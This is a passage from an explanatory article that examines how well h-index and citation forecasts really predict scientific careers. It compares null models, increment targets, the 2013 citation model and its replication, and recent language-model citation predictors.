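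The draw breaks the links between a rise and the person who achieved it, the stage of their career, and the next year's rise. It keeps the lengths of the careers and the sizes of the rises, 98 percent of which were below 5. Because the imaginary physicists have no papers or journals, Penner and colleagues used the present h-index as the only input.

A rough calculation with the formula for mixed ages gives an R² of 0.85 for forecasts of these careers, against 0.75 for the real physicists. The prominent physicists had an average h-index of 56 after an average of 40 years, so the average rise in the pool was about 1.4 points a year. The calculation assumes that the rises follow a Poisson distribution with that average, which puts 98.6 percent of them below 5, close to the real figure. It also assumes that every career lasts 40 years, so forecasts 15 years ahead can start at any career age from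 1 to 25.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the neuroscientists. If the forecasts start 5 to 12 years after the first paper, as the calculator's note implies, scientists with identical prospects would produce these scores:

| R² | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formula, real neuroscientists | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Identical prospects, all at career age 8.5 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
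| Identical prospects, ages 5 to 12 mixed | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The last row assumes, for simplicity, that yearly rises have a mean and variance of 1. The published scores lie between the two imaginary cases at every horizon. Pan told Nature that the formula's apparent success (an R² of 0.66, according to Nature) was largely a statistical artefact, and the table makes that claim plausible.

A correlation can arise even without a series of yearly draws. García-Pérez and Núñez-Antón (2013), in *Correlation between variables subject to an order restriction*, point out that two variables can be strongly related just because one can never exceed the other. The present h-index can never exceed the future one. If you repeatedly draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and call the smaller one the present and the larger one the future, the correlation between them will be 0.5, for an R² of 0.25,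 although nothing has accumulated or grown.

### Why luck can score higher than real careers

Careers made of pure luck are easier to forecast than real ones because independent draws tend to cancel out. In the calculation for physicists, fifteen years of random rises have a variance of 21, so a typical forecast is wrong by 4.6 points. The variance of the outcomes is 141, of which 102 comes from differences in career age. The synthetic h-indices therefore stay close to a straight line that climbs 1.4 points a year, and a scientist's current position on the line is a good guide to where they will be later.

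Real scientists change pace, for example when they take over a large laboratory or become a dean and stop publishing. Suppose that after the forecast each physicist's average yearly rise shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that nothing in the CV hints at the shift. Over 15 years, the shifts add a standard deviation of 4.5 points, or a variance of 20, to the forecast errors. R² falls from 0.85 to 0.74, about the level of the real physicists. Other departures from the null would also lower R². For instance, if rises vary more late in a career than early on, less of the future total's variance will have built up by the time of the forecast. The random-increment null excludes this possibility because it draws every year's rise from the same pool.

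For this reason, real careers can have more structure than the null even when their R² is lower. Real physicists' careers have more structure than the randomly generated ones, but some of it makes the total harder to forecast. The comparison therefore differs from an ordinary permutation test, in which a real statistic far above its shuffled values is evidence of structure and one below them is not.

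Whether real or null careers score higher also depends on the mix of career stages. The null careers scored higher in Penner and colleagues' comparison largely because it included scientists at every stage, from beginners to people decades into their careers. In a single cohort, real careers can score higher, as they did for the biologists, whose scores were well above what random h-index increases would give if every scientist had the same prospects.

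### Careers made from shuffled papers

The paper-shuffle null is closer to real careers, because it works with real papers. It starts from the publication lists of 200 prominent physicists:

1. Sort all the papers into pools by career year. The pool for year 7 holds everything that any of the physicists published in the seventh year of their career.
2. Take one real physicist and note how many papers they published in each career year.
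3. Deal out the same number of papers from each year's pool at random. A physicist who published three papers in year 7 gets three random papers from the year 7 pool.
4. Work out the h-index of this synthetic career year by year from the citations of the papers it received.
5. Repeat until there are 40,000 synthetic careers, then regress future on present h-index as before.

That makes 200 synthetic careers for each real one, enough to give a very precise R², though they all come from the same 200 publication lists. Sorting the papers by career year keeps the typical differences between early and late papers. The shuffle removes whatever made a particular physicist's papers better or worse than those of colleagues at the same stage, including any benefit from an established reputation.

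The shuffled careers had a high R² too. Penner and colleagues concluded that the high value reflected only the built-in correlation, since every synthetic scientist has the same chance of writing a high-impact paper and the careers are "statistically speaking, indistinguishable from each other". But the shuffle keeps each scientist's number of papers, so someone who published four times as much as a colleague will also do so in all 200 of their synthetic careers.

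Suppose that half the papers in the pools reach 10 citations, two fifths reach 15, a third reach 20 and a quarter reach 30, and that papers get all their citations at once. Scientist A publishes 20 papers in ten years, and scientist B publishes 60. Ten of A's papers have at least 10 citations, so A's h-index is 10. Twenty of B's papers have at least 20 citations, so B's is 20. If both keep up the same pace for another ten years, A will have 40 papers and an h-index of 15, and B will have 120 papers and an h-index of 30. A gains 5 points and B gains 10, although both scientists' papers were drawn at random from the same pools.

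The present h-index therefore helps predict future growth in these careers, which it cannot do in the random-increment null. A committee that picked B over A would get the person whose h-index will rise faster. Papers also keep their citation records, so a synthetic scientist who has just received a paper that is about to become famous will see their h-index rise, though their present h-index may give little sign of it.

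So the high R² on shuffled careers is only partly an artefact, and Penner and colleagues' description of this null as free of useful information is too strong. The result does support the narrower conclusion that differences in output, together with accumulation, are enough to produce a high R², even if no scientist writes better papers than another. A researcher could remove the differences in output as well by drawing each synthetic scientist's number of papers for each year from a different randomly chosen physicist, which would bring the null much closer to the random-increment version.

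### The comparison with stock indices

Penner and colleagues examined the S&P 500, the FTSE 100, the Nikkei 225, the Indian Sensex and the Brazilian Bovespa from October 1997 to September 2012. They chose stock indices because simple models are known to forecast stock prices badly. The indices' levels were far more predictable than their returns, so an analyst who reported only the correlation between levels could claim great predictive power without knowing whether to buy or sell.

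The parallel is helpful but loose. Unlike the h-index, a stock index can fall, and its high correlation comes from comparing many dates in one series instead of many people at one career age. A university that wants famous scientists on its staff may care about the level of their h-index, while an investor profits only from the change in a stock index.

### From a high score to a claim about careers

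The random-increment careers are enough to invalidate the 2012 team's inference. The imaginary physicists' future gains were completely random, yet their h-indices were easier to forecast than those of real physicists. Kording, the senior member of the team, argued in Northwestern's announcement that people with important insights "usually have been incredibly successful before". This would also be true of the imaginary physicists. For a given career length, the correlation between their h-indices at year 20 and at year 30 would be 0.82, so most of those with the highest h-indices at year 30 would already have ranked high at year 20, even though none had worked harder than the others.

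R² on totals does not allow a fair comparison between models either. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, forecast the h-indices of computer scientists using a database of 1.7 million authors. Their R² was 0.92 at five years and 0.75 at ten, much higher than the 0.67 and 0.48 for the neuroscientists. But in their data the present h-index alone had a correlation of 0.93 with the h-index five years later and 0.78 with the one ten years later, which correspond to R² values of 0.87 and 0.61.

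| | Present h-index alone | Full model | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formula, 5 years | about 0.5 | 0.67 | 34% |
| Dong and colleagues, 5 years | 0.87 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Dong and colleagues, 10 years | 0.61 | 0.75 | 34% |

The two models improve on the present h-index by about the same amount. The comparison is approximate, since the correlations and the model's scores may come from somewhat different sets of authors, and Singer's 0.5 is rounded. Still, most of the gap between 0.67 and 0.92 seems to come from the data. The computer science database includes a great many authors with a very low h-index and 159 with one above 60, so the outcomes vary widely and are easy to tell apart.

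Mixing career ages cannot explain the high score here, where the computer scientists' h-indices stayed in nearly the same order for five years. The number of years since an author's first paper correlated at only 0.11 with their h-index five years later. Age would matter a great deal in the random-increment null, where everyone's h-index climbs at the same average speed.

This is one of several signs that real careers differ from the null, and that a high R² on synthetic careers does not show that real ones are unpredictable. Another is that the neuroscientists' other four inputs raised R² from about 0.5 to 0.67. In the random-increment null, once a forecaster knows the present h-index, no other fact about a scientist can improve the forecast, so accumulation cannot explain that gain. Part of the gain could still come from a pattern of growth that all scientists share, such as slow early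 years, and that part would not help identify who is more promising.

The spread of the prominent physicists' h-indices also looks too wide to come from luck alone. Their standard deviation was 20 points. If everyone gained 1.4 points a year, differences in career length (a standard deviation of 11 years) would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 13 among physicists of the same career age. Random draws would produce only about 7.5 after 40 years. The excess could come from lasting differences in ability or resources, from long runs of good years, or from the different citation habits of subfields.

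Research on individual papers supports the idea that scientists differ in lasting ways. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) compares two models of how many citations a paper gets in its first ten years. In the R-model, each paper's impact is drawn at random from the impacts of all papers by all scientists, much as in the paper shuffle. In the Q-model, the impact is a random number multiplied by a factor, Q, that differs between scientists but stays constant throughout each career. The Q-model fits real careers well, which means that the paper shuffle removes a real difference between physicists when it assigns one physicist's papers to another.

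However, a scientist's Q does not necessarily measure talent. The same article shows that an improved version of a model in which scientists copy citations at random could also explain the finding. Earlier work on misprints repeated across reference lists had suggested that people copy about 80 percent of citations from other papers. If so, a scientist whose papers already appear in many reference lists will collect more citations, regardless of the next paper's merit.

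*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* reaches the opposite conclusion to the sceptics. Its models used the first five years of prominent researchers' careers, across eight scientific fields, to accurately predict their citation and h-index quartiles after 10, 15 and 20 years. The factors that stood out were working at a highly ranked university, publishing in one of the top five journals, publishing mostly in top-quartile journals, and co-authoring with prominent researchers.

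These results have the same weakness as the 2012 formula because the quartiles are based on cumulative totals. Half of the yearly increases in a year-10 total have already happened by year 5, and researchers who were highly cited in those first five years were also more likely to have the four advantages. Some of the accuracy would therefore appear even if the advantages had no effect after year 5. Testing for such an effect would require predicting only the citations that arrive after year 5.

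## Predicting the increase instead of the total

To test whether a model can predict a scientist's future achievements, researchers need a target that excludes past ones. Penner and colleagues forecast the increase in the h-index over a fixed number of years instead of the total, and fitted a separate regression to each cohort. In a further check, they counted only papers published after the forecast date.

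### Regressions on the increase

The new target is the increase h(t + Δt) − h(t). If yearly rises are independent draws, its mean, μΔt, and variance, σ²Δt, are the same at every career age.

For each career age and horizon, Penner and colleagues regressed the increase on the h-index, the square root of the number of papers, the number of different journals and the number of papers in leading journals. They left out career age because it is the same for everyone in a cohort. They averaged R² over the cohorts from year 2 to year 15 for the prominent scientists and from year 2 to year 8 for the younger groups.

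R² was much lower than for the totals, and they concluded that linear models "do a poor job" of predicting future impact. Data from Hirsch's 2007 study show how large such a drop can be. Hirsch took 50 physicists who had published their first paper around 1980 and compared the first 12 years of their careers with the next 12. Their average h-index rose from 14 to 24, and its standard deviation from 6 to 12. The first and last rows of the table below are correlations that Hirsch reported, and the middle row is calculated from the first row and the standard deviations.

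| Target | Correlation with h-index at year 12 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| h-index at year 24 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Increase from year 12 to year 24 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| h-index of papers published in years 13 to 24 only | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Because Hirsch rounded the standard deviations, the 0.49 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.56. More than half of the apparent predictability disappears between the first row and the last, but the rest is far from zero. If these physicists had all had the same prospects, R² would have been about 0.5 in the first row and zero in the second.

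Penner and colleagues found that the increases of prominent biologists were more closely tied to their past records than those of prominent physicists. They speculated that this was due to other factors, such as running a large laboratory. Prominent mathematicians resembled the biologists, but the study included only 50 of them. Fitting four predictors that have no bearing on the outcome by least squares gives an average R² of about 0.08 for 50 people, compared with 0.02 for 200. The penalty on large coefficients reduces this effect but may not remove it.

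The forecasts had much lower R² values for the assistant professors, young biologists and graphene researchers than for the prominent scientists. *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (2020), a survey, attributes poor forecasts for young researchers to the greater volatility of early careers. This makes the forecasts less useful to hiring committees, whose candidates resemble the assistant professors more than the 100 biologists with the most papers in *Cell*.

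The cohorts also offer a clue about why some careers are predictable. Lasting differences between people, with a τ² of about 0.36σ², roughly reproduced the biologists' scores for totals. If those differences were the whole explanation, R² for the ten-year increase would rise from 0.41 at career age 3 to 0.66 at career age 15, because a longer record shows them more clearly. But Penner and colleagues found no consistent trend with career age, apart from lower scores in the first two years. This fits better with scientists having a pace of work that lasts for some years and then changes, so that the older parts of a record add little to a forecast.

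### Which facts predict the rise

Changing the target also changes which predictors matter. As explained earlier, subtracting the present total from the outcome lowers its least-squares coefficient by exactly 1. The 2012 formula's one-year equation therefore becomes

rise next year = 0.76 + 0.37√n − 0.03h − 0.07y + 0.02j + 0.03q

The current h-index, which made up more than four fifths of the forecast total, has a small negative weight when the model predicts the increase. For the hypothetical neuroscientist with 30 papers and an h-index of 12, the model forecasts a rise of 2.17 points. The papers add 2.03 points and the h-index subtracts 0.36.

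In Penner and colleagues' regressions on longer-term increases, the h-index similarly lost most of its importance, while the numbers of papers, journals and papers in leading journals became more important. Papers in leading journals and total papers counted for more among prominent biologists than among physicists. The number of different journals had the largest weight for mathematicians, and the h-index kept more of its relative importance for physicists. Within a field, the weight on the number of papers shrank as the horizon grew, and among biologists the weight on leading journals was larger late in a career than early on. Penner and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights is likely to work for everyone.

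### Old papers keep the h-index rising

The increase is still an imperfect target, because a scientist's h-index can rise without any new work. Suppose a scientist retires with seven papers that have 9, 7, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 citations, for an h-index of 4. If each paper then gains two more citations, six papers will have at least 6 citations and the h-index will be 6.

Schreiber (2013), in *How relevant is the predictive power of the h-index?*, found that increases in the h-index often depend for a long time on citations to fairly old publications, and concluded that this makes it hard to use the index to predict future output. *Crediting multi-authored papers to single authors* (2019) describes a test of the same effect on a larger group. The researchers excluded everything each scientist published after a certain date and tracked the h-index from then on. The index kept rising, and took longer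 to level off for scientists with long careers.

A model can forecast the increase in h-index well by identifying people whose existing papers are about to collect citations. Penner and colleagues give the example of a university filling a tenure-track position. If two candidates will end up with the same h-index, the university should prefer the one whose h-index will rise because of work done there. But when predicting who will be famous in twenty years, citations to old papers count as much as any others.

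Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in their data on computer scientists. When they forecast whether a paper would count towards its author's future h-index, their F value was 0.99 for papers already published and 0.77 for new ones. Much of the 0.99 probably comes from easy cases, since many old papers already have far more citations than they need, or far too few.

### Citations to papers not yet written

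Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, separated the two sources of growth using the careers of about 150,000 scientists in the Web of Science. To avoid confusing people who share a name, Mazloumian kept only family names that appeared with a single initial, which excluded all the Smiths and Wangs. The study then used ten indicators, including the h-index and the number of citations in the latest year, to forecast two quantities:

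- **Past papers:** citations over the coming years to papers that the scientist had already published.
- **Future papers:** citations over the same years to papers that the scientist published after the forecast.

Mazloumian spaced the forecasts so that no citation counted twice, which avoids the overlap that inflated the long-horizon results for stock returns.

The indicators predicted citations to past papers well, with an R² of 0.80 for the following year and lower values at longer horizons. They explained very little of the variation in citations to future papers, even over ten years and with all ten indicators in the model. These predictions were generally worse at short horizons, probably because papers have little time to collect citations in the year they are published. The number of citations received in the latest year was the best single predictor, and the other nine indicators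 added little. Mazloumian concluded that citation indicators should not carry much weight in judging academic potential.

Mazloumian cites Hirsch as reaching the same conclusion, that "past performance is not predictive of future performance". But Hirsch wrote this about the average number of citations per paper, which correlated at only 0.23 with its value for later papers. For the h-index, the equivalent correlation was 0.61.

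Penner and colleagues also found more predictability than Mazloumian did. They divided each career into years 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. For each period, they counted only the papers published in it and the citations those papers received before it ended. The periods have no papers or citations in common, so accumulation cannot produce a correlation between them. They then compared consecutive periods on the number of papers, the square root of the number of citations, and the h-index. For the prominent physicists, all three measures had low but significant correlations, which were slightly higher between the middle and late periods than between the early and middle ones. Results were similar for prominent biologists and mathematicians, but the correlations were much smaller for the younger groups.

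The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Penner and colleagues reported correlations and Mazloumian reported shares of variance. A correlation of 0.3 among 200 physicists is highly statistically significant, but it explains only 9% of the variance, which many people would consider poor prediction.

Penner and colleagues suggested that the rest of the difference could come from their choice of scientists, which left out people who produced low-impact work and then quit. Choosing only successful people can lower a correlation by narrowing the range of outcomes, but it also raises the correlation by removing people who started well and then stopped publishing. The much smaller correlations in the younger groups, whom Penner and colleagues did not choose for lifetime success, suggest that the second effect is stronger, although many of these people had not yet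 completed fifteen years. Early leavers are unlikely to explain all of the remaining difference, because Mazloumian excluded short careers too.

The statistical methods also differed, in that Mazloumian's regression gave each scientist a separate intercept, or personal baseline. If one scientist's papers always get twice as many citations as another's, the intercepts can account for the gap and leave less for the indicators to explain. A committee comparing the two scientists would want to know about this difference, and Penner and colleagues' correlations do capture it. Mazloumian's R² may therefore understate how useful the indicators are for choosing between people.

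Penner and colleagues objected that Mazloumian had mixed scientists of different career ages. Mixing ages inflates R² for totals but can lower it for forecasts of new work. Hirsch's second sample was 27 physicists who became fellows of the American Physical Society in 1995, at very different stages of their careers. The correlation between their h-index up to 1994 and the h-index of their papers from the next twelve years was 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the sample of similar ages. Hirsch explained that some fellows published slowly and had high totals only because their careers were long.

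Forecasts for individual articles are weaker still. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review, reports on 1,025 articles in library and information science. Citations of future articles had a correlation of 0.175 with the first author's h-index (R² = 0.03) and 0.287 with the highest h-index among the authors (R² = 0.08). These figures are compatible with the higher ones for whole periods because luck affects the citations of one article more than those of five years of work. In a larger study covering 22 subjects, each additional point of h-index was associated with 2.3 percent more citations, ranging from 0.8 percent in immunology to 6.6 percent in mathematics.

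### Assuming that the recent pace continues

García-Pérez tested the 2012 equations on Spanish psychologists, including some in neuroscience, for whom the equations should have been suitable. The errors were large both for those in neuroscience and for the others. They were mostly in the same direction and grew with the scientist's h-index.

According to Nature, his own simpler rule, which assumes that researchers will keep up their recent rate of papers and citations, was as accurate as the formula. This rule is a persistence forecast of the rate at which papers and citations accumulate, instead of their total.

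García-Pérez's rule uses information that the 2012 formula's five inputs omit. Suppose two neuroscientists each have 30 papers in 12 journals, two of them in leading journals, and both have an h-index of 12 eight years after their first paper. The 2012 formula gives both the same forecast. If one wrote 20 of those papers in the last three years and the other wrote only 3, García-Pérez's rule will probably give them very different forecasts.

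Other studies also suggest that pace is a better predictor than totals. In *Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures*, Honekopp and Khan found that among 85 cancer researchers, rates of past achievement predicted publication success after 2000 better than cumulative achievement did. The best forecasts had an R² of about 0.60. Mazloumian's best predictor was the number of citations received in the latest year, which also measures current pace.

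García-Pérez's result is therefore a stronger objection to the formula than to career forecasting in general. His rule predicts different increases for different people, so it can have skill. If it does as well as the formula, the formula's only advantage for a committee is that it needs just a CV, while the rule needs several years of records.

### Acuna's reply

Acuna acknowledged the criticism when Nature asked about it, but defended the formula. His main argument was that its five inputs forecast the future h-index better than the present h-index alone, which people were already using. He added that the model was a framework for developing similar models for other groups, not a universal formula, and that his data covered only mid-career neuroscientists. He accepted that the formula could be improved, but maintained that putting objective data into a simple equation could help avoid bias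 from subjective opinion in decisions about jobs and funding.

His main point still holds when the target is the increase. At five years, the formula removed about a third of the squared error left by the present h-index, and by the identity described earlier, it removes the same share when predicting the increase. The present h-index alone has an R² of at least zero for the increase, so the full formula must have had an R² of at least about 0.34. This figure is approximate, and some of it could reflect growth shared by all scientists of a given age. Still, the formula probably had some skill at predicting which of these neuroscientists' h-indices would rise faster.

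The three meanings of skill help to clarify the dispute. Nobody doubts that the formula beats chance, but that is almost no evidence of skill when the target is a running total. Acuna's reply compares the formula with the rule already in use, and if that rule is the present h-index, he is right about the neuroscientists. Penner and colleagues asked how much a forecast adds beyond the present value, and concluded that linear models in general add little, especially for young scientists. García-Pérez asked the same question with a harder baseline that also uses the recent pace of growth, and calculated that the formula's gain over it was about zero.

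Limiting the model to one group is a reasonable defence of the equations, but the claims made for them were broader. Northwestern University said that the predictions were aimed at scientists at about the level of assistant professor and would complement peer review, not replace it. But Simply Statistics quotes the 2012 article as calling the formula "particularly useful for funding agencies, peer reviewers and hiring committees", most of whom do not deal only with neuroscientists. Outside its range, the formula can give absurd results. R Documentation's *predict_h_index*, the manual page for a program that applies the equations, warns that they may predict a negative h-index for researchers in other fields. The one-year equation gives −1.65 for someone whose only paper came out forty years ago and has never been cited.

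The argument about bias is also weak, because an equation treats equal CVs equally even though the CVs may already reflect unequal treatment. Simply Statistics pointed to criticism of the h-index for gender bias. Penner and colleagues warned that relying heavily on cumulative measures may reinforce the advantages of people who are already ahead.

### Ranking candidates

Penner and colleagues recommended that future work replace R² with measures of how well a model ranks people, because a committee has to choose between candidates. R² also depends on things that don't affect that choice. A forecast that is five points too high for everyone has a poor R² but puts the candidates in the right order. R² also rises if the data include people with very different h-indices, even if the model cannot separate the few who would compete for the same job.

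Ranking alone does not remove trivial predictability. The h-indices of the five scientists discussed earlier rose from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to 14, 22, 36, 43 and 55. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1, a perfect score, between the present and future h-indices, but only 0.2 between the present h-indices and the increases, because six of the ten pairs are in the same order and four are in opposite orders. A test that uses a ranking measure should therefore still use the increase, or new work, as its target.

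Penner and colleagues also wanted each ranking to come with a confidence score. Suppose a model forecasts that one candidate's h-index will rise by two points more than another's over five years, and that its typical error is 4.6 points per person. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the first candidate's h-index will rise more is about 62 percent. A committee that saw only the ranking might think the choice was clear.

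### Forecasts since 2020

Later studies have not consistently adopted these changes. *Investigating the contribution of author- and publication-specific features to scholars' h-index prediction* (2022) still forecasts the h-index itself and cites earlier models with an R² of 0.93 as the standard, though it notes that one of those models performed worse for younger researchers. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* also forecasts totals, and it studies the 100 people with the highest h-index in each of eight fields. It reports that 92 percent of them had at least one of the four early advantages. A hiring committee would instead need to know what share of people with those advantages become prominent.

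Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, came closer to the recommendations by using rankings and a target other than citations. They ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics by their h-index in a given year, and compared that ranking with one based on scientific awards five years later. The average Kendall correlation was 0.32 for the h-index in 2004 and 0.24 for the h-index in 2014. A version of the index that divides each paper's citations among its authors correlated better, at 0.36 and 0.33. The ordinary index's decline persisted when Koltun and Hafner left out researchers who averaged more than 100 coauthors per paper, so papers with hundreds or thousands of authors were not the main reason for it.

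The number of awards is also a running total. A physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 2008 still had it in 2019, so part of the correlation between the h-index in 2014 and awards in 2019 comes from prizes already awarded by 2014. The h-index may partly be identifying people already known to be eminent. Ranking researchers only by the awards they won after 2014 would remove this part, as would comparing the h-index with a baseline that counts the awards each person had by 2014.

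## Forecasting the citations of a single paper

A paper's citation count is also a running total, but a simpler one than a scientist's h-index. For most papers, yearly citations rise for a few years and then decline, so a forecaster can fit a curve to the first few years and extend it without guessing what the scientist will publish next.

### The 2013 model

In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) modelled a paper's citations over time using three factors. *Preferential attachment* makes a paper's chance of another citation proportional to the number it already has, because highly cited papers are more visible. *Ageing* reduces that chance as the work loses its novelty. *Fitness* covers whatever else makes one paper attract more citations than another. They inferred a paper's fitness from how other scientists responded to it, without trying to measure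 its quality.

Together, these give the number of citations after time t:

c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as time passes, and m is the average number of references in a paper. Wang, Song and Barabási set m to 30 throughout and report that the choice does not affect their results. That leaves three numbers to estimate for each paper:

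- λ is its fitness relative to other papers.
- μ sets how soon the citations come. The paper collects the bulk of them in a time of roughly e^μ.
- σ sets how long they keep coming.

In the formula, citations arrive at a rate of λ × (ageing curve) × (c + m). Each citation speeds up later ones, and adding m allows an uncited paper to get its first citation. In the long run Φ approaches 1, so the lifetime total is m(e^λ − 1) and depends only on λ. It is about 52 citations for λ = 1, 192 for λ = 2 and 573 for λ = 3.

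For one paper from the *Physical Review* journals, the best fit gave λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The value of μ makes sense if time is in days, since e^7.38 days is about 4.4 years. The paper is forecast to receive about 500 citations over its lifetime.

### The claimed accuracy

Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the three numbers to a paper's first 5 or 10 years and extended the curve to year 30, with an envelope showing the forecast's uncertainty. They tested this on 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s that had at least 10 citations after five years. For 93.5 percent of them, the true total at year 30 was within two standard deviations of the forecast. This result is for 5 years of data according to the article's text, but for 10 according to the figure's caption.

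The 93.5 percent measures whether the envelopes were wide enough and is a poor measure of how close the forecasts were. If a model forecasts 2,000 citations with a standard deviation of 1,000 and the paper gets 180, the forecast still counts as a success.

Three other growth curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models, did much worse. More than half of the papers ended up with citation counts over two standard deviations above the forecasts. Wang, Song and Barabási also tested their own model without preferential attachment. It performed almost the same for papers with fewer than about 8.5 lifetime citations, but failed for papers with medium or high impact. None of these alternatives was a simple rule, such as predicting that a paper's citation total would stay the same.

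Wang, Song and Barabási argued that early citations are a poor guide to a paper's eventual total. They found that papers from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B* with 5 to 9 citations after two years diverged in their totals over the next 18 years. Papers with λ near 1 converged on similar totals. But λ is estimated from a paper's citation history. Unless the fit used only the first few years, choosing papers with the same λ is nearly the same as choosing papers with the same eventual total, so their convergence is to be expected.

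### The replication and the reply

In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis. (The Wang of the 2013 model is Dashun Wang.) For 14.75 percent of papers, the fitted μ was above 5, the fitted λ was above 10, and the prediction errors were enormous. If time is in years, a μ above 5 means that a paper needs more than 148 years to collect the bulk of its citations, and a λ above 10 means that it will eventually have more than 660,000. Wang, Mei and Hicks reported that the model predicted long-term citations less well than a persistence forecast, which uses only the short-term count.

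Such values can arise because a few years of data cannot always distinguish a modest paper near its peak from a new one that will eventually be cited far more. The table shows the formula's output for two invented papers, with time in years.

| Citations after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2, μ = 1.61, σ = 1 | 3 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 52 | 176 |
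| λ = 12, μ = 4, σ = 1.75 | 4 | 13 | 24 | 38 | 54 | 2,396 |

The curves differ by at most two citations in the first five years and by more than 2,200 after thirty. If a real paper's citation totals after each of the first five years were 4, 13, 24, 38 and 54, the second curve would be the better least-squares fit, and it predicts almost five million lifetime citations.

The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the large average errors resulted simply from overfitting, and that standard regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, would avoid them. They added that the model can identify the papers at risk, and that it beats the naive rule with or without regularisation.

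Shen, Wang, Song and Barabási (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, tried one such remedy, a prior distribution on fitness. The prior pulls each paper's estimate towards typical values, so it would strongly penalise the λ of 12 in the table. On every collection of papers they tested, the model did better with the prior than without it. It also beat two methods that rely only on the correlation between early and later popularity, and its lead over them grew with the forecast horizon. Both are harder baselines than persistence because they allow for growth. *Search for Evergreens in Science* (2017) reports that the version with the prior fits past citations less closely than the original but predicts better.

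### Why a few papers can reverse the ranking

The developers and their critics still contradict each other about the model without a prior. Both could be right if they summarised the errors differently. Suppose a naive rule is off by 40 citations on each of 100 papers, while the model is off by 10 on 85 papers and by 1,000 on the other 15. The model is more accurate for 85 percent of the papers and has a lower median error (10 against 40), but its average error is about 159, roughly four times the naive rule's.

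In this example, the naive rule has the lower average error if the model's 15 bad forecasts are off by more than 210 citations each. If the errors are squared before averaging, the threshold falls to about 100 citations. The 2013 test ignored the size of such errors, because it counted each paper outside its envelope once, however far outside it was.

The right summary depends on the use. A university that adds up forecasts for all its papers should worry about the average, since one absurd forecast can spoil the sum. An editor who wants a rough idea of how one paper will do may care more about the median, provided that the absurd forecasts are easy to spot. Most of them should be in the replication, because a λ above 10 is visible when the forecast is made. The user would still need another forecast for the papers with a λ above 10, about one in seven.

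Averages also need care because citation counts are so uneven. Traag (2022) reviews the evidence in *Citation models and research evaluation* and concludes that the counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution. With the spread that one reviewed study found within fields, the mean number of citations is almost twice the median. Traag also suggests that the same paper could have received a different number of citations, so even a perfect model would make errors. To account for this uncertainty, the model in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) uses a paper's early citations and its journal's impact factor to estimate the probability that the paper will reach a given number of citations.

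### A fifty-year test

*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) compared the 2013 model with the naive rule on 4,669 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1960 and 1968. Reia and Fontanari fitted each method to the first ten years of citations and forecast each paper's total at year 50. They also tested an epidemic model and ARIMA, a general-purpose method for forecasting time series.

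Reia and Fontanari sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation histories, from those cited mostly early to those cited mostly late. The naive rule forecast best for the earliest class, which held 36.1 percent of the papers. The 2013 model was clearly the best for the other three, though its average error was still about 40 percent for the latest class. Papers in that class had about a 60 percent chance of being among the most cited tenth. The epidemic model did about as well as the naive rule on four representative papers. ARIMA fitted the full histories almost perfectly but forecast worst for the two earliest classes.

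This result favours the model more than the replication did, even though the error measure gave the naive rule an advantage. The naive rule can only forecast too low, so its percentage error cannot exceed 100%, whereas a model that forecasts too high can have a larger error. Ten years of data probably also helped the model, by making the kind of confusion shown in the table of invented papers less likely.

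The naive rule's win is hard to use in practice, because Reia and Fontanari used all fifty years to assign the classes, and in year 10 nobody knows for certain which class a paper will belong to. They also did not test a version of the rule that multiplies each paper's total by the average growth of older papers, which would have corrected the rule's tendency to forecast too low. Like the 2013 test, theirs covered only papers with at least 10 citations in their first five years, about a fifth of those published.

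### Forecasts on the day of publication

More recent work tries to forecast a paper's citations before it has any. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke et al., 2026) combines a language model's representation of the title and abstract with a network of the paper's references, authors and venue, and was trained on 800,000 papers. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) uses only the title, abstract and publication date. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh et al., 2026) is a benchmark of forecasting tasks, including citation forecasting, built from 98,000 AI papers.

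| | Target | Methods compared | Simple rule included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Impact | Cumulative citations at the end of each of the first five years, and of the first five months | Five trained text, network and language models; three Qwen language models without training on the task | No |
| MIRAI | Citations within a fixed window of one to five years | GPT-4o and Hermes 3 without training on the task | No |
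| PreScience | Citations within a fixed window of 12 months | Decision-tree models using text and author records; an AI agent that designs its own method | No |

All three targets are totals that start from zero at publication, so each total is also the increment. Unlike a scientist's current h-index, a paper's starting total doesn't help with the forecast, and a persistence forecast would be zero for every paper.

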